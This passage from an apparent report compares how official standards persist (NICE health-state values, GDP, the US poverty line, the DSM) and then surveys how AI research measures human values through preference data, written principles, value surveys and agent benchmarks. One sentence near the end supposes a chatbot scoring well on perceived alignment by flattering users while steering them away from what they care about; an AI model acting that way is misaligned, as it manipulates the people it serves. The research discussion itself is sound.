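Patients would not always gain if NICE used their answers, because this could strengthen the case for extending their lives but weaken the case for curing them. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and people who have it value it at 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years gains 4 QALYs using the public's values but only 2 using the patients'. Ten more years of life with the condition gain 6 QALYs using the public's values and 8 using the patients'.

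Time trade-off questions are also about people's own health, not about how the health service should treat others. OHE points out that when researchers ask people how to allocate care at the end of life, many put better quality of life ahead of longer life. The new value set tends to favour longer life. Both results come from the public's preferences, so NICE could use either and still be following those preferences.

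Some respondents consider a state worse than being dead, and offering them fewer healthy years can't produce a value below zero. The 1993 interviewers instead asked them to choose between dying at once and living for 10 years, first in the state and then in full health. If someone is indifferent when the 10 years consist of 6 in the state and 4 in full health, the state's value v satisfies 6v + 4 = 0, so v is −0.67. Someone who would accept three months in the state only in return for 9.75 healthy years gives it a value of −39. In a simple average, that answer would cancel out those of 39 people who rated the same state as good as full health.

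The researchers dealt with this by dividing the healthy years by 10 and adding a minus sign, which turned −0.67 into −0.4 and −39 into −0.975. This stopped a few people from dominating the average, but the researchers, not the respondents, set the limit of −1. *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead* criticises the approach because people face fundamentally different tasks for states better than dead and states worse than dead. The 2023 interviews used a newer method that puts 10 healthy years before the illness, so that respondents can always give up healthy years, but its values also stop at −1.

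These details have large effects. Over a third of the states in the old UK value set are worse than dead, compared with about 5 per cent in the English set. The worst possible state has a value of −0.594 in the old UK set, −0.285 in the English set and −0.567 in the new UK set. Taken literally, a negative value means that a drug that keeps someone alive in that state does harm, even if she wants to live. Schneider (2023), in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, questions negative values, setting being dead at zero, and averaging individual preferences to produce social ones.

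### Equal QALYs and the disability-rights objection

NICE starts from the principle that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it, but it makes exceptions. If a condition is severe enough, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained from treatment by 1.2 or 1.7. The higher weight applies, for example, when patients stand to lose at least 18 QALYs compared with the general population. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE can use a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. These rules can matter as much as the survey. If the £25,000 treatment that now gains 0.5 QALYs qualified for the 1.7 weight, its gain would count as 0.85 QALYs. That works out at about £29,400 per QALY, which is back within the standard range.

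A health service that counts every QALY equally can still treat people unequally. Suppose a treatment costs £120,000 and adds five years of life. It gains 5 QALYs, at £24,000 each, for someone who spends those years in full health, but only 3, at £40,000 each, for someone who spends them with a disability valued at 0.6. A health service that applied the threshold strictly would fund the treatment for people without the disability and refuse it to people who have it. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since people who already have the misfortune of a disability would also get lower priority for treatment. Disability-rights campaigners add that the low values come mostly from people who have never lived with the disability. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold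 to decide what it covers.

Defenders of the QALY reply that NICE appraises a treatment for everyone with a condition and doesn't rank individual patients, so it would not refuse a wheelchair user a heart operation on the ground that her extra years would score less. This answers the most alarming version of the objection, but the reply is weaker when the disabling condition itself shortens lives, as Duchenne muscular dystrophy does, because the low value then applies to every patient the treatment might save.

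Defenders also argue that low values help disabled people get treatment, because a drug that relieved a disability valued at 1 would gain no QALYs. This is a good argument against simply raising the values, but analysts could count each added year of life equally for everyone and still use the survey values for improvements in health. The drawback is that a drug that adds a year in severe pain would get as much credit for that year as a drug that adds a year in good health.

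The new value set generally gives ill health higher values, which eases the worry that extending disabled people's lives counts for too little but makes it harder to justify paying to improve those lives. NICE reviewed 214 recent appraisals and found 39 in which the medicine might have seemed less cost-effective under the new values. It said people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis could be among those who lose out. It recommended the change anyway because it considered the new values more accurate, and promised to train its committees to use the flexibility they already have. But a more accurate survey does not address the objection to using the public's preferences in this way.

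### What kept the old weights in use

Technical doubts best explain the delay after the English value set appeared in 2018. NICE received specific criticisms from outside reviewers, supported a study designed to address them, and adopted the result about five months after it was published. If NICE had wanted to keep the old weights regardless of the evidence, it would have had little reason to support a new survey.

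However, NICE required the English values to pass an audit before it would use them, but kept using the old ones without anyone having to show that they still represented the public. NICE and the health department had warned in a joint paper that values which misrepresent the public could lead to bad decisions about public money. That concern also applied to the old weights, which came from interviews that were by then 25 years old and had left out people in institutions. In 2026 NICE made much the same point, writing in *Better data for better decisions* that the old data "simply does not reflect how people today think about health". Some caution was reasonable, because companies and committees would have had to adjust twice if NICE had adopted a faulty set and then replaced it, but this does not show that the old weights were better.

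Before 2018, NICE probably kept the old survey for a simpler reason. Nobody had offered it a new national survey, and commissioning one was expensive.

Comparability with past decisions seems to have played a smaller part. NICE's *Position statement* told companies to convert answers from the five-level questionnaire into the old values, using a particular formula "for consistency" with its methods guide. Researchers could then move to a better questionnaire without changing the values, which made the old values easier to keep using. But once NICE had a new value set it trusted, it accepted that new decisions would use different values from old ones.

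There is little evidence that commercial interests protected the old weights. Makers of cancer drugs gain from the new values and makers of migraine drugs lose, and Biz and colleagues note that the English set would have had similar effects. The industry as a whole therefore had no obvious reason to support or oppose the change, and its trade body's worries did not stop NICE from going ahead in 2026. Private lobbying remains possible, since official papers would be unlikely to record it.

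Interests clearly affected another part of the same rule. A health minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government had agreed to raise the threshold as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States (Parallel Parliament, *Prescription Drugs*, 2026). NICE announced the higher threshold and the move to new health-state values at the same time (NICE, *The EQ-5D-5L*), but the two changes followed different timetables. Ministers could change the threshold by direction, and the new one took effect in April. To change the values, NICE needed a survey it trusted, and it adopted one almost seven years after agreeing that a new study was necessary.

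## National income, poverty and psychiatric diagnosis as standards

NICE kept its 1993 health-state values for decades but replaced them once it had a survey it trusted. Other official standards have a more mixed record. Governments have revised the rules for measuring national income many times but still use the figure for a purpose that its first American compiler warned against. The United States still uses a poverty line based on food spending in 1955 but has added a second measure. American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their list of mental disorders in 1973, after which the rest of the list became harder to change.

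### What Kuznets counted

In 1932 the US Senate asked the Commerce Department for national income figures. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending to end the Depression, but nobody had enough data to decide where the money should go. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study, which reached the Senate in January 1934.

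National income was the market value of everything produced in a year, minus the materials and equipment used up in producing it. In *National Income, 1929-32*, Kuznets explained that he had left out the work of housewives because it belonged to family life and he had no reliable way to price it. He thought its value for 30 million families must be "imposing indeed", and he admitted that the omission distorted the picture of the Depression, when families were buying less and doing more for themselves.

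He also left out earnings from crime. He wrote that an investigator who did not want to impose "his own scale of values" had to follow the law, but this meant adopting the legislators' scale instead. Bootleggers' earnings didn't count in 1932, but a brewer's would have counted two years later because Prohibition had ended.

Even among figures for market income, the measured size of the slump depended on the definition. "Income produced" includes the savings and losses of businesses, while "income paid out" covers only what individuals received. The figures come from the revised estimates that Kuznets (1934) published in June in *National Income, 1929-1932*. He considered the price adjustments rough.

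| Measure | Fall from 1929 to 1932 |
|---|---|
| Income produced | 53% |
| Income paid out | 40% |
| Income produced, adjusted for prices | 30–40% |
| Income paid out, adjusted for the cost of living | about 25% |

Kuznets expected people to misuse national income figures by concluding that a 30 per cent fall in income meant a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income was twice as well off. He objected that total income does not show how income is distributed or how hard or unpleasant the work was. He concluded that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" as he had defined it.

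The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) quotes this sentence without its last three words, which makes it sound like a rejection of any link between income and welfare. Kuznets believed there was a link, and on the previous page he wrote that income paid out per person, adjusted for prices, was "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare". He objected to people using the figure without knowing its definition.

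### Seven decades of revision

Gross domestic product (GDP), which later became the headline figure, measures production within a country's borders and doesn't subtract wear and tear on equipment. Countries calculate it using the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international rulebook. The UN Statistics Division's *Historic Versions of the System of National Accounts* traces the SNA to a 1947 report by a League of Nations committee under the economist Richard Stone. The first edition appeared in 1953. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts* lists revisions in 1960, 1964, 1968 and 1993, followed by the 2008 edition. In June 2025 the UN's Economic and Social Council recommended a new edition to all member states.

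Some of these revisions reversed Kuznets's choices. He doubted whether people living in their own homes should be counted as earning rent from themselves, so he left out this rent, which he estimated at about $2.7 billion for 1930. Modern accounts include it, as well as illegal sales between willing buyers and sellers. Britain added estimates for drugs and prostitution in 2014. Statisticians treat such changes as technical, although each involves a judgement about which activities count as production.

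GDP still excludes unpaid housework. The Conversable Economist (2017), an economics blog, put the value of this work at about 23 per cent of US GDP. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and household production worth 23. If parents replace 5 units of care at home with 5 units of paid nursery care, GDP rises by 5 per cent, but the total of paid and unpaid work is still 123.

The 2025 edition goes further to address criticisms of GDP. Harper (2025) explained to the UN's expert group, in *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability*, that statisticians will now treat the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, loses 15 to wear and tear and uses up oil worth 10. Its net domestic product would be 85 under the old rules and 75 under the new ones. Its GDP will still be 100, so a government that quotes GDP will report the same figure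 as before. The new edition also includes standard breakdowns of household income by tenths of the population, and chapters on well-being and sustainability. Unpaid household services go into separate "extended accounts". Countries are supposed to apply the new rules by 2029–30.

All of this improves the measurement of economic activity, which the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) still describes as the system's subject. A change of purpose would mean that governments stopped judging their success mainly by that activity. No edition of the rulebook could cause that by itself, because the rulebook never required them to judge success that way.

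Statisticians have warned against using GDP to measure well-being for as long as people have done so. According to the consultation draft of the 2025 edition, published by the United Nations, compilers routinely advise that GDP "cannot and should not" be considered a direct measure of well-being. Another draft, from the UN Statistics Division, mentions only "limitations" in using GDP this way. The second wording is closer to Kuznets's view but easier to ignore.

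### What depends on GDP, and the search for something beside it

Governments have built national accounts into their financial arrangements. The UN Statistics Division advises the committee that works out how much each member state pays the UN. According to EU Reporter, the European Union uses GDP and national income to set members' budget contributions and share out its structural funds. Countries that would lose money under a new measure therefore have a reason to oppose it.

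GDP also has an advantage over most of its rivals because statisticians calculate it from accounts that have to balance. One person's spending is another's income, so errors show up as gaps. *WISE Accounts* (2026) argues that GDP owes its success to this system, and that critics are mistaken to offer only an index or a list of indicators. If this is right, GDP's dominance is partly earned. A finance minister can use the accounts to trace how a tax cut might affect spending and saving, which she couldn't do with a happiness score.

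The current effort to supplement GDP began with the Pact for the Future, a 2024 agreement among UN members. An expert group chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig was appointed in May 2025 and published its report a year later. It proposed 31 indicators, covering areas such as health, security, social cohesion, inequality and natural capital. The group wanted to keep GDP and wrote that GDP's "track record speaks for itself".

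Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and the group preferred figures that many countries already publish regularly. During its consultations, many people cautioned against indicators that were politically sensitive or methodologically contested. These are sensible ways to get indicators adopted by nearly 200 governments, but they favour whatever earlier statisticians decided to count. The group made exceptions for measures of social cohesion and subjective well-being, which countries have often tracked poorly.

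A list of 31 indicators needs no weights, so governments can accept it without agreeing on how much each part matters, but they can't use it to say whether a country is doing better overall. According to the United Nations (2026), members are divided on whether to have a headline number. In a paper circulated in September 2026, which drew on more than 160 submissions, some favoured none, others a few, and others a single composite index. The UN plans to resume talks in November under Spain and Malaysia, leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Even if these succeed, GDP will remain in use alongside other figures.

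### A poverty line made from food

The US poverty line began as a research tool. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, wanted to compare the risk of poverty for different kinds of families, and presented her full method in *Counting the Poor* (1965). She knew of no agreed list of everything a family needs, but the Department of Agriculture had worked out what an adequate diet cost. She took the cheapest of its food plans, designed for temporary or emergency use, and multiplied its cost by three, because a 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food.

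For a family of four in 1963, the average threshold came to $3,128 a year:

- The food plan cost about $1,043, or roughly $20 a week for the whole family.
- Multiplying by three gave $3,128, which left about $2,085 for housing, clothes, transport and everything else.

She used a multiplier of 3.7 for couples because smaller households spend a smaller share of their income on food. She set lower thresholds for farm families because they grew some of their own food.

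The calculation involves several judgements as well as nutrition and arithmetic. Orshansky assumed that a family was poor if it could afford only an emergency diet, but not if it could afford slightly more. She also assumed that poor families should be able to divide their money as the average family did. She acknowledged the line's limits, writing that if nobody could say how much was enough, it should still be possible to say "how much, on an average, is too little".

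President Johnson declared a war on poverty in 1964, and the agency in charge of it needed a definition of poverty. It adopted hers as a working measure in 1965, and in 1969 the Bureau of the Budget made a slightly revised version the official one for federal statistics. Gordon Fisher, a government analyst, recounts in *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds* (1992) that Social Security officials tried in 1968 to raise the line modestly because living standards had risen, but other agencies blocked them. A committee then decided to adjust the thresholds each year only for changes in consumer prices.

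Officials have changed the poverty measure little since then. In 1981 they abolished the separate thresholds for farm families and for households headed by women. They have kept the same multiplier and still define income as cash before tax. By 2023 the average threshold for a family of four had reached about $31,200, almost exactly ten times the 1963 figure, in line with the rise in consumer prices.

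Whether this counts as keeping the standard the same depends on what the standard was. An income at the poverty line still buys roughly what it did in 1963, but it has fallen from about half of the median family's income then to less than a third by 2023. Food also takes up a much smaller part of household budgets today, perhaps an eighth, so repeating Orshansky's reasoning would give a multiplier of 8. The 1963 food budget, adjusted for prices, is about $10,400, which would put the threshold at about $83,200. Almost nobody would call a family poor at that income. Her method therefore can't be updated mechanically, and anyone who revises the line has to decide again what poverty is.

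### Why the United States has two poverty measures

In 1995 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended a new official poverty measure. It would base the threshold on what families spend on food, clothing and shelter, adjust it for local housing costs, and compare it with the money a family has available to spend. That amount would include tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, and exclude taxes, medical bills and the costs of going to work.

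In 2021 Congress temporarily expanded the child tax credit. Under a measure that counts tax credits, 5.2 per cent of children were poor that year, and 12.4 per cent in 2022, after the expansion had ended. The official child poverty rate ignores tax credits. It was 15.3 per cent in 2021 and 15.0 per cent in 2022, so it did not reflect one of the largest changes in child poverty in the country's history.

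Since 2011, the Census Bureau has published the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which is based on the panel's proposal. The officials who designed it announced from the start that it would not replace the official measure or determine who qualified for benefits. They had good practical reasons, because many programmes use a simplified version of the official line to decide eligibility, and a new line would have moved money between groups and places. In 2023, for example, 9.7 per cent of people aged 65 and over were poor under the official measure and 14.2 per cent under the supplemental one, largely because of medical costs. The new line would also have counted more people as poor in states with expensive housing and fewer in cheaper states.

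People also disagreed about what poverty means, which better data on incomes would not resolve. The supplemental thresholds rise when typical families spend more on necessities, even if prices stay the same. Critics such as Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation objected that a family could then become poor because other families were doing better. Supporters think this is correct, since what a family needs to take part in ordinary life depends on how others live.

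Legislators also adapted to the old poverty line by setting eligibility at multiples of it, such as 130 per cent for food assistance and 138 per cent for the expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A legislator who thinks the line is too low can raise the multiple for one programme without persuading anybody to redefine poverty. This makes a flawed standard less harmful and reduces the pressure to replace it. In 2023 another National Academies panel recommended making a revised version of the supplemental measure the country's main one, 28 years after the first panel asked for a replacement.

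### The vote on homosexuality

The first two editions of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published in 1952 and 1968, classified homosexuality as a disorder. Many psychiatrists regarded this as a medical finding. Their evidence came mostly from patients. For example, a well-known 1962 study by Irving Bieber and colleagues compared 106 homosexual men with 100 heterosexual men, all of whom were in psychoanalysis.

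The psychologist Evelyn Hooker had already tested men who were not patients, in a study published in 1957. She recruited 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, matched them for age, education and intelligence, and gave them the personality tests that clinicians then used to detect disturbance. Expert judges who didn't know which men were homosexual found no significant difference in adjustment between the groups, and couldn't reliably identify the homosexual men from their tests. The sample was small, and Hooker had found many of the gay men through a gay rights organisation and excluded anyone in therapy, so the study could not show how common mental illness was among gay men in general. But psychiatrists had claimed that homosexuality was itself an illness, and even a small group of healthy gay men was evidence against that.

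The evidence had little effect on the manual for more than a decade. Gay activists disrupted the association's meetings in San Francisco in 1970 and Washington in 1971, then won places on its panels. In 1972 John Fryer, a psychiatrist who feared for his career, spoke in a mask and wig as "Dr. H. Anonymous" and told his colleagues that many of them were gay. Robert Spitzer, a member of the committee on the manual's terms, met activists, arranged a debate in 1973 and drafted a proposal.

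Spitzer asked what all mental disorders had in common. He proposed that a condition should count as one only if it regularly caused distress or was regularly associated with a general impairment in functioning. Homosexuality met neither criterion, since many gay people were content and led successful lives. In December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove it from the list of disorders. Opponents forced a referendum of the members the following spring. About 10,000 psychiatrists voted, and 58 per cent supported the trustees.

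Critics have cited the vote ever since as proof that psychiatry isn't a science. *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981), Ronald Bayer's standard history, also gives politics a large part in the outcome. But research could only show how gay people were faring. To call a way of living a disorder, psychiatrists also had to judge which kinds of distress and impairment mattered, and they had made such a judgement in 1952 without a referendum. A more serious objection is that only psychiatrists could vote on how to classify other people.

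The removal was also incomplete. The trustees replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were troubled by their orientation. The 1980 edition had a similar category, which the association dropped in 1987, and a last reference to distress about sexual orientation remained until 2013. Rules that relied on the diagnosis stayed in force after it was removed. US immigration law had excluded gay people as having a "psychopathic personality". The Public Health Service stopped certifying them as such in 1979, but Congress didn't repeal the exclusion until 1990.

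### Hyman on categories treated as real things

In 1973 the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) was a thin booklet that many clinicians ignored. Robert Spitzer then led the third edition, published in 1980, which made the manual far more important. Psychiatrists had often disagreed about the diagnosis of the same patient, so his team gave each disorder a list of observable symptoms and a rule for how many were needed for a diagnosis. This improved reliability, but it did not show that the categories corresponded to distinct illnesses.

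Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, described what followed in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010). The categories were meant to be provisional, but people came to treat them as real things, which he called reification. Researchers who wanted a grant or a publication had to select their subjects by DSM diagnosis. Drug companies ran their trials on patients with DSM diagnoses because regulators approved drugs for those diagnoses, and insurers and courts used the categories too. Studies of families and genes suggested that many of the boundaries were in the wrong places. Patients often met the criteria for several disorders at once, and relatives of people with one disorder had a higher risk of others.

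Patients diagnosed with major depression can have very different symptoms. The diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations meet this rule. Two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. Researchers who look for a single biological cause of depression in a group selected this way may therefore be studying several different conditions.

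Hyman's main concern was that if every study recruited by the existing diagnostic categories, nobody would collect the data that could reveal better ones. A new well-being questionnaire faces a similar problem when reviewers judge it by its agreement with the old one, but the problem in psychiatry is worse because the data are missing altogether. From 2009 the National Institute of Mental Health gave researchers an alternative by encouraging them to study features such as fear or working memory across diagnostic boundaries. Clinicians continued to use the manual, partly because nobody had yet produced a cause-based classification that worked better with patients.

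### Why some changes went through

The histories contain changes that succeeded and changes that did not, often within a single standard.

| Proposed change | Who could decide | What users would have to redo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove homosexuality from the DSM | One professional association | Delete one category | Adopted in 1973, completed in 2013 |
| Rebuild the DSM around causes | The same association | Research, drug approval, insurance, training | Not adopted; separate research framework |
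| Redefine the US poverty line | The White House budget office | Benefit rules and a long time series | Second measure published since 2011 |
| Count resource depletion as a cost | UN member states, through their statisticians | National accounts, but not GDP | Adopted in 2025, due by 2029–30 |
| Stop using GDP as the main sign of progress | No single body | Budgets, forecasts, public habits | 31 further indicators under discussion |

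An authority with the power to change a standard seems to help, but it isn't enough. The budget office could have redefined poverty at any time since 1969. The cases differ most clearly in how much else had to change. The psychiatrists could delete one diagnosis without changing the rest of the manual, and statisticians could subtract depletion without touching GDP, but a new poverty line would have altered who received money. Where replacing a measure would have had wide effects, officials tended to add a second one, which let them satisfy critics without taking anything away from those who relied on the first.

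The people whom the standard harmed were also unusually well placed to challenge it in 1973. Gay activists knew which organisation had classified them and when it met, and some of the organisation's members were gay. Their opponents defended the diagnosis with a factual claim that Hooker's evidence could contradict. Parents who do unpaid work have no comparable meeting to disrupt, and no experiment could show that their work belongs in GDP.

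Other explanations fit these cases too. GDP and the DSM may have lasted partly because they came early, but also because they do their main jobs well and nobody has offered anything better. Attitudes to homosexuality were changing in many countries, so the diagnosis might have disappeared by the 1980s even without the protests. The cases are too few and too different for anyone to tell how much each factor contributed.

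The cases also cannot show how often standards become entrenched, since they are well known because they lasted or because people fought over them. Suppose governments adopted 200 social measures in the 1960s, replaced 180 of them within 20 years and kept the other 20. A historian studying famous standards today would mostly find those 20 and might conclude that early choices nearly always stick, although nine out of ten did not. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need a list of measures compiled when they were adopted, including the ones since forgotten.

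## How AI research defines and measures human values

AI researchers who measure human values have no official definition to follow, and many never say what they mean by a value. This makes their measures harder to criticise than GDP or the poverty line, whose definitions official statisticians publish. Researchers still need some measure, because alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Most use one of four kinds of measure, each based on different evidence.

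| Kind of measure | Sample item | Evidence of a value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Which of these two answers is better? | A choice |
| Fixed principle | Which of these two answers is more honest? | A judgement by a rule written in advance |
| Value survey | How important is family in your life? | A position on a scale |
| Elicited reason | What should a good answer to this person pay attention to? | A reason for choosing |

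### Preference comparisons

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job far from her ageing parents. One answer stresses her freedom to build a career, and the other stresses how much she and her parents may miss each other. A rater picks the better answer, and developers collect thousands of such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, they then do two things:

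1. They fit a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers, so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher.
2. They train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

Developers usually train a reward model on the assumption that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If 60 per cent of raters choose an answer about freedom over the alternative, its score is about 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same whether every rater leaned slightly towards freedom, or 60 per cent cared about nothing else and 40 per cent found the answer appalling. In both cases, a chatbot trained heavily to maximise these scores will mostly give the answer about freedom. Developers who use this method have therefore decided how much a minority's opinion counts, perhaps without noticing.

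A rater's choice also doesn't show why she made it. She may value autonomy, or she may have liked the answer's tone. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer when someone's choices fit both a value and a superficial taste. In one item, a user is choosing between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One adapts to its users and tries not to harm the people involved, but may leave past mistakes uncorrected. The other works the same way for everyone and corrects past mistakes promptly. A user who picks the first may care about avoiding harm or may just like adaptable software.

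The researchers showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always preferred options that combined the same value with the same taste. They then put the value in one option and the taste in the other, and asked the model to predict which the user would choose. They put about 12,000 such questions to each of nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the newest from April 2025. On average, the models predicted that the user would choose the value 30 per cent of the time. Individual models ranged from 23 to 40 per cent, all below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to only 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent.

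In a related test, human participants who knew which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice 91 per cent of the time. The models had to work out the value for themselves, so their scores can't be compared directly with this figure. Models also did well when given the same information, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from the choices.

A low score is not clearly a mistake either, since the examples supported both explanations equally and people do sometimes choose by taste. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept this and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw score. They also describe their perfect overlap of value and taste as a worst case. Still, if the choices in a preference dataset fit two explanations, more choices of the same kind can't show which is right, and what the model learns depends on its own tendencies.

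### Helpful, honest and harmless

Developers can instead write down what makes an answer good. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Raters can then compare answers on one of these qualities at a time. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that the three resemble duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross: to do good, to keep faith with others and to avoid harming them. Like Ross's duties, Anthropic's principles can conflict. If a user asks what is wrong with her first novel and the honest answer would devastate her, the principles don't specify how much honesty the chatbot should give up.

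Someone has to set that balance even when summarising test results. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI (Johnson, 2026), criticises a 2022 chart in which Anthropic's researchers combined all three qualities into one accuracy figure. Readers of such a chart can't tell whether a model became more or less honest as it became more helpful. Weighting autonomy against social ties poses the same problem, although a government would normally publish its weights.

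In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a list of written principles, which it uses to compare answers in place of human raters. Anthropic has also collected principles from the public. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticizes the principles people voted for as an odd mixture of policies, goals and hopes, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who support the second statement may want opposite things from the AI.

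Other researchers set the verdicts as well as the principles. ETHICS, a widely used benchmark, contains the sentence "I pushed the elderly man in the wheelchair to the ground", which a model should label unacceptable. Few people would dispute that label, but Johnson objects to the claim that the dataset as a whole represents shared human values. Its creators hired crowdworkers and took some scenarios from an English-language Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and they reported these details mainly in an appendix. The forum users' judgements may be sensible, but researchers who use the benchmark need to know whose judgements they are relying on.

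### Schwartz's values and the World Values Survey map

Social scientists measured values long before chatbots existed. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values defines values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about which goals are desirable. In his account, values apply across situations, and people rank them by importance. He identified ten that he expected to find in every culture: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

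He arranged them in a circle in which neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Someone who acts on universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature, will often have to give up some power. One of his questionnaires consists of short portraits of people, such as a man who likes to think up new ideas and do things his own way. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale.

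Some people give high answers to everything, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each respondent's average from their scores. Suppose Ana scores 6 on self-direction and 5 on tradition, while Ben scores 4 and 3. If these were the only two values, both would end up with +0.5 and −0.5, which means they have the same priorities. The correction removes the effect of a habit of giving high answers, but it also removes any real difference in how much Ana and Ben care about values in general.

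Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about subjects including religion, family and politics. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map the world's cultures on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions about God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and is based on questions about political priorities, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and trust. The map plots each country's average answers as a single point, so it does not show disagreement within a country.

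Researchers dispute whether the scores mean the same thing in every country. If people in two countries held identical views on abortion, but one questionnaire translated "justifiable" with a harsher word and everybody there answered a point lower on the ten-point scale as a result, that country would move towards the traditional end of the map. Statisticians check for this problem by testing whether the questions relate to the underlying value in the same way in each country. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods applied such tests to the survey's main value dimensions and found that scores were comparable only among a small group of rich democracies.

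Welzel and Inglehart replied that these tests set the wrong standard. They argued that a country's average can be meaningful even if answers to different questions correlate only weakly among its citizens, and that the averages predict other national characteristics, such as level of democracy, as expected under the theory. This is good evidence that the averages contain information, but it doesn't rule out a one-point shift caused by translation. Even a modest shift could change which country is nearest to a given AI model on the map.

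### Survey questions put to AI systems

Between 2022 and 2023 Johnson built the World Values Benchmark at Google to compare language models with survey respondents. She estimated how likely a model was to give each possible answer to a question, averaged the estimates over several wordings, and compared the result with the spread of answers in each country.

The wording of a question strongly affected the answer. When Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model from that period, how important family was in its life, it answered that its family was "super important". When she asked how important or not important family was, it answered in one case that it would choose its friends over its family. LaMDA had neither friends nor family, so its answers could only reflect patterns in its training text and the wording of the question.

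Her results for LaMDA and PaLM, a later Google model, also varied by question. The models' answers on abortion and religion resembled those of Americans, but on whether people would object to gay neighbours, the closest matches were Russia and Vietnam. The cultural map, which doesn't show these differences between questions, placed PaLM nearest to countries such as Spain and Luxembourg. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues put five OpenAI models on the same map in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* and found them all close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

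A model's survey answers may differ from its behaviour when it can act. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Its 4,335 tasks, set in 394 simulated environments, draw on value definitions from 28 psychological inventories, including Schwartz's. Each task sets two values against each other without telling the agent. The researchers prepared two sample solutions for each task, one favouring each value, and psychologists checked the material. A language model then compares the agent's behaviour with both solutions and scores it for each value. The scoring treats the two values alike, so an agent doesn't lose points for favouring hedonism over conformity.

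Dong and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found broadly similar profiles. On Schwartz's values, the agents scored highest for security, with an average of 6.93, followed by self-direction and universalism. They scored much lower for benevolence, at 5.23, which people in most countries put at or near the top. But people described themselves in a questionnaire, while the agents completed office tasks, so researchers would need to give people the same tasks to tell whether agents care less about others than people do.

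The profiles also changed with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh with a basic harness and second with a popular one called OpenClaw. The researchers could also reorder an agent's priorities on purpose. Adding written instructions called skills to the harness put an average of 3.7 out of 5 values in exactly the position they had chosen, compared with 1.3 for a prompt alone. A score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and a regulator who tested the model alone could learn little about the product people use. Dong and colleagues want people to use their benchmark for supervised audits, not as a training target.

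Researchers can also test alignment by asking users for their opinions. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) adopts Schwartz's definition of a value, but its questionnaire measures whether an AI system seems to understand and act on a person's values, not which values the person holds. Respondents rate 13 statements, such as "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes."

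The researchers collected 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies, removed most of them, and asked seven experts to judge the 274 that were left. Around 600 people in the United States and Britain then rated examples of AI systems on the 106 items that remained. One common statistical rule suggested that the answers reflected eight underlying factors, and another suggested six. The researchers kept two, understanding and behaviour, because a plot of the data levelled off after the second. This is an accepted way to decide, but other researchers could reasonably have produced a different scale from the same answers.

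The scale did detect an obvious contrast, with people giving clearly higher ratings for behaviour to a self-driving car that waited before turning across traffic than to one that took a risk. The ratings also correlated with trust, at about 0.6. Hegemann and colleagues say explicitly that they measure perceived alignment, which can differ from actual alignment. A chatbot could score well by flattering its users while leading them away from what they care about, or score badly for telling them an unwelcome truth. Most participants also judged a short clip or a written exchange involving somebody else, so the study can't show how people would rate a system after months of use.

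### Asking people for their reasons

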